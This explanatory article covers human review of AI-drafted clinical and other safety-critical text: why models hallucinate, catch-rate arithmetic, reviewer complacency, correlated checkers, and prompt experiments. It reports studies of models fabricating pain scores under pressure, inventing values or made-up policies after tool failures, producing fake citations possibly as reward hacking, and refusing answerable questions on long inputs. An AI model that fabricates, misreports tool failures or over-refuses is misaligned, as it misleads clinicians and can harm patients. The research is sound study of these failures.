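# Human verification of AI-written text where errors can cost lives

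## What a human check of AI text involves and how much it can catch

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Hospitals use such models to draft clinical notes, replies to patients and summaries of records, and some emergency and technical services use them for messages and advice. The organisations that use the models (deployers, as distinct from the developers who build them) commonly require a person to read each text before anyone relies on it. The model's text is then a draft, the person who checks it is the reviewer, and the reviewer's recorded approval is the sign-off, after which the text counts as the reviewer's own.

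The condition matters most in life-safety settings, meaning uses where a wrong sentence can injure or kill. Answering patients' messages is one of them, though it looks like clerical work. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (2024), physicians assessed a model's unedited draft replies. They saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments and a risk of death in one. Most of the harmful replies misjudged how urgent the situation was. A polite reply that tells a patient to mention a new symptom at the next appointment can look normal even when the symptom calls for an ambulance.

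The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls the clinician who reviews AI-written text "the final filter". *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026), a proposal for training junior doctors, says this filter works only if the reviewer is competent at reviewing and actually does the review. It also notes that the big studies of AI scribes (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note) measured time and workload but tested neither condition.

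### Why fluent text can be false

A language model splits the text it receives into short units and turns them into numbers. It uses these to calculate which units are likely to come next, appends one, and repeats the calculation until it reaches a stopping point. Kuhn (2026) explains in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* that an AI scribe starts this calculation from a transcript of the consultation and formatting instructions. No step in this process compares the finished sentence with what happened in the consultation.

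Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace false statements to both stages of a model's training. In the first stage, the model learns the patterns of a very large body of text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would misjudge whether a statement is valid. As a consequence, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

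The second stage of training could teach the model to say that it does not know, which researchers call abstention. But most of the tests that developers tune their models for give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

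A scribe has less need to guess because the transcript is part of its input, but it can still make errors. Kalai and colleagues also discuss output that contradicts the prompt. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, for example, the same model answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews a stronger claim, a proof that no language model can be free of false output across all possible inputs. However, the proof does not give an error rate for the notes of one clinic.

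AI text is hard to review because it is fluent whether or not it is correct, as *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026) puts it. An incorrect draft may therefore lack the warning signs often found in a tired colleague's note, such as a gap, a question mark or an unfinished sentence.

### One note from recording to sign-off

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Augnito Research, 2026) includes the transcript of a consultation and the note a model drafted from it. (Augnito sells scribe software.) The patient has had burning pain in his upper stomach for three weeks. He has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months and is allergic to penicillin. The doctor examines him, stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach and orders a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers.

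The process begins with an audio recording. *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe* describes a deployed system in which clinicians recorded visits on their own phones and the encrypted recordings went to cloud servers. Anything nobody says aloud is missing from the recording. In Augnito's example, the doctor tells the patient, "You have some tenderness when I press here". If she had pressed in silence, the tenderness would be missing from every later stage, and only she could add it back, from memory.

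Speech-recognition software then turns the sound into a transcript by choosing among word sequences that could fit it. Noise, overlapping voices and unfamiliar accents make errors more likely. Kuhn cites a study of home-health visits in which the software transcribed Black patients less accurately than White patients. The software also assigns each sentence to a speaker, and a mistake here can change the meaning even when the words are right. The patient's remark that his father had ulcers could end up in his own history, or the doctor's question about black stools could be recorded as the patient's complaint. A reviewer can catch such errors by comparing the draft with memory or with the transcript. If the transcript itself is wrong, the recording would show what was said, provided the system kept it.

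Next the language model condenses the transcript and arranges it as a note. It can record a symptom that the patient denied, keep a statement that somebody later corrected, or present a guess as a fact. Augnito's sample note contains two small examples, both in phrases that look like the work of a careful clinician. The patient said that he had smoked for about fifteen years, and the note gives him a "15 pack-year history". A pack-year means a pack a day for a year, so the figure is right only if he smoked a pack a day, and nobody asked him how much he smoked. He also said that the pain "sometimes" wakes him, but the note says "frequently".

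Finally, the doctor opens the draft in the patient's record, edits it and signs. Kuhn advises checking whether the key information is there, whether the note attributes it to the right person, whether the visit supports it, and whether corrected statements appear in their final version. This is usually the last time someone who was in the room reads the text while the visit is fresh in their memory, and the next clinician will read it as the record.

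The scribe's reviewer has an advantage over other reviewers because she witnessed what the text should accurately describe. A doctor who approves a model's summary of a long patient record may never have read the record. To check the summary properly, she would have to do much of the reading it was meant to save her.

### Fabrication, omission, wrong detail and inference

A fabrication is a statement presented as fact that neither the source nor reality supports. Many studies call this a hallucination, though they differ on what the term covers. An omission is something important in the source that the draft leaves out. A wrong detail is something in the source that the draft misreports, such as a dose, a date, a side of the body, or a yes-or-no answer.

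An error's category is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Amoxicillin, a penicillin, is part of the standard treatment for *H. pylori*. The stomach patient may receive it if the draft of his note omits his penicillin allergy or lists a sulfonamide allergy instead. The false allergy is easier to catch because it is on the page, where the doctor may notice it, whereas she has to remember the missing one. Kuhn makes the same point about omissions, which accounted for about three-quarters of the errors in one simulated test of five scribes.

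Fabrication is harder to tell from legitimate inference than the definition suggests. The doctor in Augnito's transcript never says "peptic ulcer" or names gastro-oesophageal reflux disease (GERD), but the draft lists both under its assessment. A reader who demands explicit support for every statement would call both diagnoses fabrications. A clinician probably would not, because months of ibuprofen, pain after meals, burning that rises into the chest, a father with ulcers and a test for *H. pylori* suggest that the doctor had these conditions in mind.

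Augnito's group sorts such statements into five tiers. Direct statements, paraphrases (including a drug's generic name for its brand name) and reasonable clinical inferences count as supported. Statements with no basis in the conversation and statements that contradict it count as hallucinated. The hallucination rate depends heavily on where this line is drawn, so a reported rate means little without knowing what was counted. On 100 consultations, a language model told to accept only explicit statements marked an average of 35.2% of claims as hallucinated. With instructions that allowed inference, and with medical reference works to consult, the figure was 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%. As a vendor, Augnito has an interest in the lower number, and similar averages do not prove that the software and the annotators flagged the same claims.

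The permissive rule has a drawback too. The draft states "Peptic ulcer disease" without "likely" or "suspected", although the test results are not back yet. It also suggests considering a referral to a specialist, which Augnito's group accepts as standard care, but the doctor never mentioned a referral, and a note is supposed to record her plan. A sensible rule would accept an inference if a trained clinician would draw it from the source and the draft states it with no more certainty than the source allows, though only the doctor can tell whether it was her own view.

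### The arithmetic of release

Suppose that a hospital produces N drafts, that a share e of them contain an error that matters, and that reviewers find and correct a share d of the flawed ones. This last share is the catch rate. The number of flawed drafts that get through is

N × e × (1 − d).

Suppose a hospital uses AI to write 1,000 drafts, 4% of them flawed, and reviewers catch 60% of the flawed drafts. They correct 24 of the 40 and miss 16. The hospital then buys a better model, which leaves only 2% of drafts flawed. The reviewers see that the drafts are nearly always fine, so they relax and catch only 20% of the flawed ones. They correct 4 of the 20 and again miss 16.

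The offset has a limit. If reviewers were catching less than half of the flawed drafts, halving the model's errors must reduce the number that get through, even if reviewers stop checking altogether.

An average catch rate can also hide which kinds of error reviewers miss. Suppose 10 of the 40 flawed drafts contain a wrong detail and 30 contain an omission, and reviewers catch 90% of the wrong details and half of the omissions. The overall catch rate is still 60%, but 15 of the 16 flawed drafts that get through contain an omission.

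Relaxing is not necessarily a lapse, either. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a reviewer should check if the aim is to waste as little time as possible overall. In this model the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time that it takes to find one. Correcting an error costs R minutes, and an error that gets through costs somebody c minutes later on. The reviewer should stop when one more minute of checking saves just one minute of expected cost. That happens when

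e × exp(−V/κ) = κ / (c − R).

The left-hand side is the share of drafts released with an error, and the right-hand side does not contain e, the share flawed before checking. So as long as checking is worth doing, a better model shortens the check but does not change the share released with an error. With Lijo's illustrative values (κ = 5, R = 10, c = 600 minutes), that share is 0.85% whether 4% or 2% of the drafts were flawed. The checking time falls from nearly eight minutes a draft at 4% to a little over four at 2%.

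If an error can kill, c is enormous, and by the same formula the reviewer should check very thoroughly. But c falls on the patient, so a doctor with a full waiting room who weighs only part of it against the time spent checking will stop earlier. Misplaced trust makes this worse. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who still checks but believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value lets through ten times as many errors. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that compared short financial briefs with company filings. When given an error rate ten times too low, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment included no human reviewers, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure it in people.

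### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Research on human attention suggests that reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, although most of it predates language models and concerns other tasks. The oldest of this research, on vigilance, shows that people watching for infrequent, unpredictable signals get worse at noticing them over time. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which nobody could sustain efficient attention for hours. These findings are relevant to a reviewer's twentieth note of the day but apply less well to a single note, because the signals in vigilance experiments are brief and a draft stays on the screen.

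Studies of prevalence come closer because their images remain in view until the observer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* stresses this difference. In a simulated baggage search cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that observers missed. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

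In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 29 publications to find out how observers change when targets are rare. They separated sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from its surroundings, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it raised the criterion substantially, by 1.8 standard deviations. People missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms, which for someone checking a draft would mean marking fewer correct statements as wrong. If this carries over to text, a reviewer who passes a rare error may be able to see it but want more evidence before reporting it.

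The effect may be smaller than the experiments suggest. It was stronger when people were told after every trial whether they had been right, and a doctor who signs a flawed note seldom hears about it. In some classification tasks without such feedback, the shift ran the other way, and people broadened the category as true cases became rarer. Caruso and colleagues also found signs that small studies with striking results had inflated the average. Checking a dose also differs from looking for a knife in a suitcase, because a wrong dose looks like a right one and the reviewer has to know or look up the correct figure.

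The prevalence effect alone would not produce the hospital example above either. If half of 1,000 bags contain a target and observers miss 10% of the targets, 50 get through. If 1% of the bags contain a target and observers miss 40%, only 4 get through. For a better model to bring no gain, reviewers would have to check less.

People monitor automated systems poorly, especially when the systems are highly reliable. Human-factors researchers call this automation complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment that varied a system's reliability. People detected more of the system's failures when it failed more often, but even then they did worse than people who did the whole task by hand.

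Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the output leaves out. In the stomach patient's case, the doctor might let "frequently" stand although she heard "sometimes", or overlook the allergy because the draft omits it. AHRQ notes that the bias grows under time pressure and high workload, the same conditions that lead hospitals to buy these tools. Raka and colleagues cite Ohde and colleagues, who argue that the field has underestimated the mental effort of reviewing a language model's output, since people take the easiest path and rely on the machine. A doctor reading a finished note doesn't have to decide what mattered in the visit, as she would if she wrote it herself.

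The pattern looks similar outside medicine. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes delivered code with hidden defects. They often missed the defects while feeling highly confident, in some cases after misreading evidence of them.

It is less clear whether training helps. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded from the studies available then that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Raka and colleagues argue that medical schools can teach the skill of reviewing AI notes through exercises on drafts with planted errors, though they say their framework still needs testing. Both positions can be right, since practice might teach doctors what to look for without making them look every time.

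### When a second check helps

A deployer that distrusts a single reviewer can add another. Suppose a second reviewer, who also misses 40% of flawed drafts, reads the same 1,000 drafts. If her misses are independent of his, she catches 60% of the 16 flawed drafts he missed, leaving about 6. If she misses the same drafts he did, all 16 remain.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. For two checkers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that both miss an error is

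p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The protection multiplies only when ρ is zero. In the hospital example a correlation of 0.5 would leave about 11 flawed drafts, halfway between the 6 of two independent checks and the 16 of a single one. Better checkers have even more to lose in relative terms: with miss rates of 10% and 5%, both miss 0.5% of errors if they fail independently and as many as 5% if their failures coincide.

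Two checkers can easily miss the same error, because some errors are hard for everyone. For example, a second doctor who was not at the consultation cannot know that the patient mentioned penicillin. LLM judges, which are language models used to find faults in another model's text, also share blind spots. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a panel of nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that two models often give the same wrong answer, and do so more often when both are accurate overall.

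So far, the evidence suggests that using a judge from a different developer helps only a little. In tests that read true-or-false verdicts from the models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the verdicts were read another way. Choosing a more accurate judge would generally help more than choosing an unrelated one.

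Hospitals have long used second checks by people, and many require two nurses to verify dangerous drugs. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children in hospital. The nurses mostly followed the rule, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent, according to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026). In the rest, the second nurse typically knew the first nurse's answer before looking, which researchers call a primed check. Primed checks brought no significant benefit over one nurse checking alone. When nurses double-checked without being required to, errors were fewer and less serious, though nurses who choose to check may also be more careful in other ways. Zhao and colleagues add that a second check can dilute responsibility,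 so that each nurse pays less attention, which means that adding p₂ to the formula may raise p₁.

Priming may affect a lone reviewer too. If a doctor reads the scribe's draft before recalling the visit, her memory of what the patient said is no longer an independent check on the draft.

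## Experiments on instructions: whether telling a model not to fabricate works

Deployers rarely train the models they use, but they do write the prompt, the instructions a model receives with each transcript or question. Adding "do not make anything up" is easy, and if it worked, reviewers would have fewer errors to catch. Researchers have tested many such instructions. Some cut fabrication sharply, but one popular request roughly doubles it. The most successful ones give the model something specific to write when it has no answer.

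### What a stated penalty should do

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to tests in which a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know". Their remedy is to make wrong answers cost something and to state the cost in the instructions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t lies between 0 and 1. If a model's answer has probability p of being correct, then answering earns on average

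p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so t is the confidence threshold below which the model should abstain.

If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. When a model is 60% confident in a dose, stating it has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 90% confidence, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. A hospital that thinks a wrong dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good would set t at 0.99.

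Kalai and colleagues want this rule in the mainstream tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, which marks software patches right or wrong. Earlier researchers mostly put penalties into special hallucination tests, so other tests still reward guessing. It also matters that the test states the threshold. Otherwise no single model is best, because some thresholds favor a model that guesses more often and others favor one that abstains more often.

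That proposal concerns what developers reward during training. A deployer who copies the rule into a prompt doesn't reward the model for following it, because training is over. The instruction can work only if training has already taught the model to follow similar instructions.

### Warnings and permission to abstain

In one experiment, a simple warning reduced fabrication but did not eliminate it. Omar and colleagues (2025) put one false term into each of a set of short patient case descriptions and checked whether six models would elaborate on it as if it were real. Across 5,400 outputs, a cautionary prompt lowered the rate of elaboration from 66% to 44% for the six models overall, and from 53% to 23% for GPT-4o. All six models are now old, so these percentages are a poor guide to how current models behave.

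Telling a model when to abstain seems to work better than a general caution, at least on short questions. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three older OpenAI models 50 questions. The models could not properly answer most of them, because the accompanying text lacked the answer, two sources contradicted each other, or the prompt demanded a confident reply to a question that had no answer. With no instruction, the models hallucinated on 30% to 50% of the questions, mostly by answering when they should have abstained. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient cut this to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and to 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

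In a second test, Hintsanen removed the accompanying text and told the models to abstain. Both GPT-4o models abstained on all 100 questions, but GPT-3.5-turbo, the weakest model, answered 38 of them. The test counted any answer as a hallucination, even a correct one, so it measures whether models follow the instruction more than whether they are truthful. The instruction also led models to refuse questions they could have answered. In the first test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each refused one of ten such questions. That is too few questions to give a reliable rate, but these refusals are the drawback to look for in any study of this kind.

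In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, De and Pavuluri (2026) ran a clinical version of the experiment, using recordings of volunteers who held one hand in cold or warm water while reading out neutral sentences such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks." A simple classifier could detect pain from the sound of the voice somewhat better than chance, but not from the words. A model given only the transcript therefore has no basis for a pain score, and any confident score is a fabrication.

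Six of the seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, abstained on 99% to 100% of these transcripts when asked neutrally for a score from 1 to 10, so telling them that abstaining was acceptable could barely raise the rate. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, abstained on 58% when asked neutrally and on 91% when told that abstaining was acceptable.

De and Pavuluri then tested the opposite instruction, with a prompt saying that a physician needed a rating immediately and that "refusing or abstaining is not an option in this workflow". They tried three wordings of this demand. GPT-5.2 abstained on 18% of transcripts under one wording and on all of them under another. Claude Haiku 4.5's abstention rate ranged from 29% to 100%. Only DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained at least 90% of the time under all three. A hospital that tested a single wording could easily have judged GPT-5.2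 either safe or unsafe under pressure, depending on which wording it chose.

When GPT-5.2 fabricated a pain score, it usually gave the lowest one and stated low confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B did worse, giving a score with at least 70% stated confidence in 53% and 76% of trials, respectively. One model turned "10 inches" into a pain score of 10 with complete confidence. De and Pavuluri treat the low-confidence scores as the milder failure, which is fair as long as somebody sees the confidence. If the patient's record keeps only the number, a patient in severe pain appears with a score of 1. A compulsory field without a "not stated" option puts much the same pressure on a model as the physician's demand, though the form's designer may not think of it as an instruction.

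On some tasks, telling current models not to fabricate can't improve their answers because they already fabricate nothing. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) generated an encyclopedia of a fictional universe and gave extracts of up to 512,000 tokens (the short units of text that a model reads) to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Some questions were about facts that the extract didn't state. The models fabricated nothing in 5,760 answers.

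Eliav also asked the models to confirm figures that contradicted the text. The models agreed with the wrong figure in at most 8.3% of answers for any combination of model, text format and length. This is the closest newer counterpart to the test by Omar and colleagues, but it is easier because the text contained the right figure, whereas nothing in Omar's vignettes corrected the invented terms.

Refusals did rise with the length of the text. On the questions with wrong figures, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from refusing none at 2,000 tokens to refusing 90% at 128,000, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 15% at 2,000 to 79% at 512,000. As Eliav points out, a model that refuses everything also fabricates nothing, so the fabrication rate of zero means less for the longest texts. It is more convincing up to about 64,000 tokens, where the models still answered nearly every question whose answer was in the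 text. A hospital that gives a model years of records should probably worry about refusals as well as fabrications.

### Asking for sources

Reviewers want a source for each claim, so asking the model for citations seems a sensible precaution. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this in a pre-registered study, meaning that the hypotheses and analysis were fixed before the data were collected. Twelve versions of openly available models answered 900 questions on US case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third of the questions had no correct citation because they asked about something that did not exist. Three of the versions were base models, which had completed only the first stage of training. The other nine had also gone through post-training, the second stage, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly.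 Nearly every model that the public uses has been post-trained.

With no extra instruction, the post-trained models put at least one fabricated citation into 34% of their answers. When the prompt asked for at least two academic citations, the figure rose to 74%. It was 45% when the prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources, so length accounts for only part of the rise. Naboulsi later added three more models and got almost the same result for the post-trained ones, 35% and 75%.

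The exact percentages are uncertain. An answer counted as fabricated if any of its citations was false, so a prompt that produces more citations raises the rate even if each citation is no more likely to be false. An LLM judge with web search decided which citations were real, and when Naboulsi checked a sample by hand, about a fifth of the citations it had called fabricated were not fabricated. In the analysis as first registered, before a correction for false citations that the software had accepted, the rate rose from 32% to 57%. It rose in every version of the analysis and in all three subject areas.

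There are two plausible explanations. One follows from the incentive account: if the people or programs that rate answers during training count citations without checking them, they reward invention. Naboulsi built a simple scorer that used only surface features of citations, and it rated the post-trained model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs. Almost all of that advantage disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations. The other explanation is that a model asked for two citations simply obeys and writes two, even without a database to search. Naboulsi did not vary the rewards during training, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

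A deployer does not need to decide which account is right, since both suggest asking for sources only when the system can look them up. Even then, some hallucinations may remain. Naboulsi cites an evaluation of commercial legal research tools that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of cases, although all the tools searched a database before answering.

Another of Naboulsi's prompts asked the model to say plainly if it was not certain a source existed, because "uncertainty is preferred over a wrong citation". On the medical questions, the share of answers with a fabricated citation fell from 43.5% to 14.5%. These figures combine base and post-trained models. Base models supplied a quarter of the answers, so even if they had fabricated nothing, the post-trained models' rate with this prompt was at most about 19%.

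The permission reduced fabrication most on questions without a correct source, where it fell from 55% to 14%. It fell from 29% to 8% on questions about obscure but real works, and only from 16% to 11% on questions about well-known works. Much of the reduction came from models giving no citations, as the share of answers with any citation dropped from 68% to 32%. Some of the omitted citations would presumably have been correct. The size of the permission's effect is also less certain than that of asking for citations, because one of Naboulsi's checks suggested that the judge treated answers to this prompt differently from the rest.

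### A named way to report failure

Many systems let a model call tools, which are programs that fetch information the model doesn't have, such as a laboratory result. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied what happens when the tool returns nothing usable. In one scenario, a user asks for a patient's latest haemoglobin value, and the tool might return the status "ok" but "[REDACTED]" in place of the number. The honest response is to report that the value could not be retrieved. Sethi and colleagues counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value anyway or blamed an invented policy for withholding one.

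They tested their main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 688 such failures across 16 fictional systems. With a prompt like those deployers write, which included a sentence telling the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. Removing that sentence lowered the rate to 10.2%.

The rate of dishonest responses depended heavily on whether the tool reported its failure. When the tool returned an error message, none of the responses under the deployer's prompt were dishonest. When it returned "ok" with a redacted value, the model had to infer the failure and often missed it, and 45% of the responses were dishonest.

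Sethi and colleagues then compared three remedies. Adding an instruction to verify that the result contained the requested information left 6.5% of responses dishonest. Replacing the sentence about relying on the tool with that instruction left 4.5% dishonest. Requiring the model to write a line before its answer, either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", left 0.9% dishonest. Compared with the original prompt, 92 of the 688 responses changed from dishonest to honest and one changed from honest to dishonest.

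The researchers attribute the difference to the status line, which gives the model an approved alternative to answering. A model told to verify is still expected to answer, and isn't told what to write if the check fails. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the status line's effect, because the winning instruction also listed what counts as a failure, including an empty result, a redacted placeholder, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape. Those are largely the same failures the researchers had built into the test, so a hospital whose software fails in a way not on the list might see a smaller benefit.

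The status line also had a smaller effect when Sethi and colleagues added it to the standard prompts of three agent frameworks, which are software kits for building systems around a model. Dishonest responses fell in all three, for example from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI, but between 3.6% and 6.1% of responses were still dishonest. None of the nine frameworks they examined had a default prompt with instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

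The biggest gap in the study is that every tool result in it was unusable, so a model that wrote "FAILED" every time would have scored perfectly. The data don't show how often the line would make a model reject a good haemoglobin value. If this happened regularly, users would learn to ignore the warning. A deployer would have to test the line on working tools before relying on it.

Even so, the line could help a reviewer. When the model wrote "FAILED", the text below it was an honest report in more than 99% of cases, but when it left the line out, it fabricated in nearly half. Ordinary software can search for the line and send any answer without it to a person. Another Gemini model graded the responses, and the researchers checked its grades against a human's on only 30 of them, but grading errors could not easily explain such a large difference.

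A simpler fix may be to change the hospital's software instead of the instructions, so that every empty or redacted result becomes an explicit error message. The model already reports that kind of failure honestly. Sethi and colleagues suggest this fix as a next step but have not tested it.

### Stated stakes and scoring rules

A deployer might want a model to be more cautious about doses than about appointment times, and a stated confidence threshold is meant to allow this. Moon (2026) argues in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that a threshold works only if the model has the option to abstain, has a usable estimate of the probability that it is right, and compares that estimate with the threshold. A rise in abstention shows only that the model is using the option to abstain.

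Moon tested twelve versions of small open models on short factual questions, using the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues in a form where an abstention earns t points and a wrong answer earns nothing. (The best policy is the same as before.) Some prompts added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." With the threshold at 0.75, the wording made an enormous difference to how often the models abstained:

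| Prompt | Share of questions on which the models abstained |
|---|---|
| The scoring rule alone | 20% |
| The rule plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |
| The rule as a penalty in points | 24% |
| The rule in two paraphrases | 35% and 10% |
| The rule plus a request for brevity | 9% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |

The threshold itself had almost no effect on how often the models abstained. With the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. One model declined many questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one, which is inconsistent unless the threshold changed the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

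Moon also tested prompts that stated the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so the model only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the models averaged 0.04. They did better when the prompt presented the comparison without a question or an answer.

Larger models respond more to a stated confidence threshold, though not enough. Moon reports that in a test by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a program that abstains on everything. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, only partly followed the threshold. An extra percentage point of confidence offset only about two-thirds of a point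 of threshold, when it should have offset a full point. Without a stated threshold, the model tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%, which would be reckless for a drug dose. Moon also reports that GPT-4o was too cautious when the threshold was low, abstaining on 47% of questions although the prompt had told it to answer whenever it was more than 10% sure.

How the prompt describes abstaining may matter more than how severely it describes mistakes. *I-CALM* (2026), as Moon summarises it, found that models were far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. The status line's success fits this finding, since it also made the alternative explicit without threatening a penalty.

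If the model does not apply a threshold, other software can. Moon asked each model in a separate conversation whether its own answer was correct, converted the reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the probability was above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this let through 46% of answers, of which 71% were correct. The "I abstain" line let through only 7%, of which 82% were correct. The external threshold did clearly better under the scoring rule because it kept many more useful answers.

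But the advantage was fragile. At 0.75, Moon found no clear difference between the two methods. A threshold calibrated on one set of questions and applied to a harder set did worse than abstaining on everything. A hospital would need to calibrate on its own cases, with known right answers, and recalibrate whenever the model or the mix of patients changed.

Training did not fix the problem in Moon's trials either. A model trained to abstain according to the stated threshold answered only 1% of questions when the threshold was 0.75, but more than 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. Scribe prompts may well ask for concise notes, and the people writing them would not expect that request to disable a safety behaviour.

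Developers have their own guidance on how their models should handle uncertainty. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. It also asks the model to adjust its confidence where a mistake could do serious harm. Anthropic, in its constitution for Claude models, asks them to acknowledge what they don't know and to convey no more or less confidence than they have. Like Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI holds that abstaining should rank above being wrong, but its ranking doesn't specify how sure a model should be before it states a dose. The deployer has to choose that threshold, and Moon's results give little reason to expect that writing it into the prompt will be enough.

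### Errors the model does not detect

Telling a model not to fabricate can only stop a fabrication if something in the model's processing distinguishes that fabrication from a true statement. Suppose ten statements in a batch of drafts are wrong, and the model's own estimates mark three of them as doubtful. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would remove those three but leave the other seven, because its estimates don't mark them as doubtful.

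How well models tell their right answers from their wrong ones depends on how they are asked. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. The models later decided whether to give each answer to a user or reply "I don't know". When a correct answer and a wrong one were picked at random, the models' stated confidence was higher for the correct one between 51% and 68% of the time, where a useless measure would score 50% and a perfect one 100%. Stated confidence was considerably better at predicting which answers the models would later give to the user. High stated confidence is therefore much better evidence that a model will stick to its answer than that the answer is right.

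Abstention was somewhat useful as a sign of error in this experiment, since in every test the models abstained more often after a wrong answer than after a right one, by 3 to 22 percentage points. The probabilities that the models assigned to the answer options were a better signal, and ranked right answers above wrong ones 62% to 80% of the time. Software can read these probabilities in some systems, but many commercial models do not expose them.

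Naboulsi found something similar for citations. A program trained on the internal activity of one small model could tell its fabricated citations from its real ones in about 89% of such pairs. A general detector of true and false statements did no better than chance on the same citations. The result suggests that a deployer with access to a model's internals could detect some fabrications, though Naboulsi notes that it does not show the model "knew" a citation was false.

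Checking whether a model repeats itself has a related weakness. Hintsanen tested a software filter that asked each question three times, rephrased it once, compared the answers with the source text and blocked those with too little support. When two sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini tended to pick one and repeat it, so the filter let through 70% of these answers. With the instruction to abstain, neither model made an error on the same questions, because they could read the contradiction in the text.

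That contrast and the tool failures suggest that instructions work well when the model can detect the problem from its input, whether as a missing fact, a contradiction or an error message. The draft note on the patient with stomach pain, from the previous section, gave a "15 pack-year history" although nobody had said how much he smoked. A good instruction might have prevented that, since the gap was visible in the transcript. But if the speech-recognition software had turned "fifteen years" into "fifty years", the model would have copied the mistake, and no instruction could have revealed it.

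### From short answers to clinical notes

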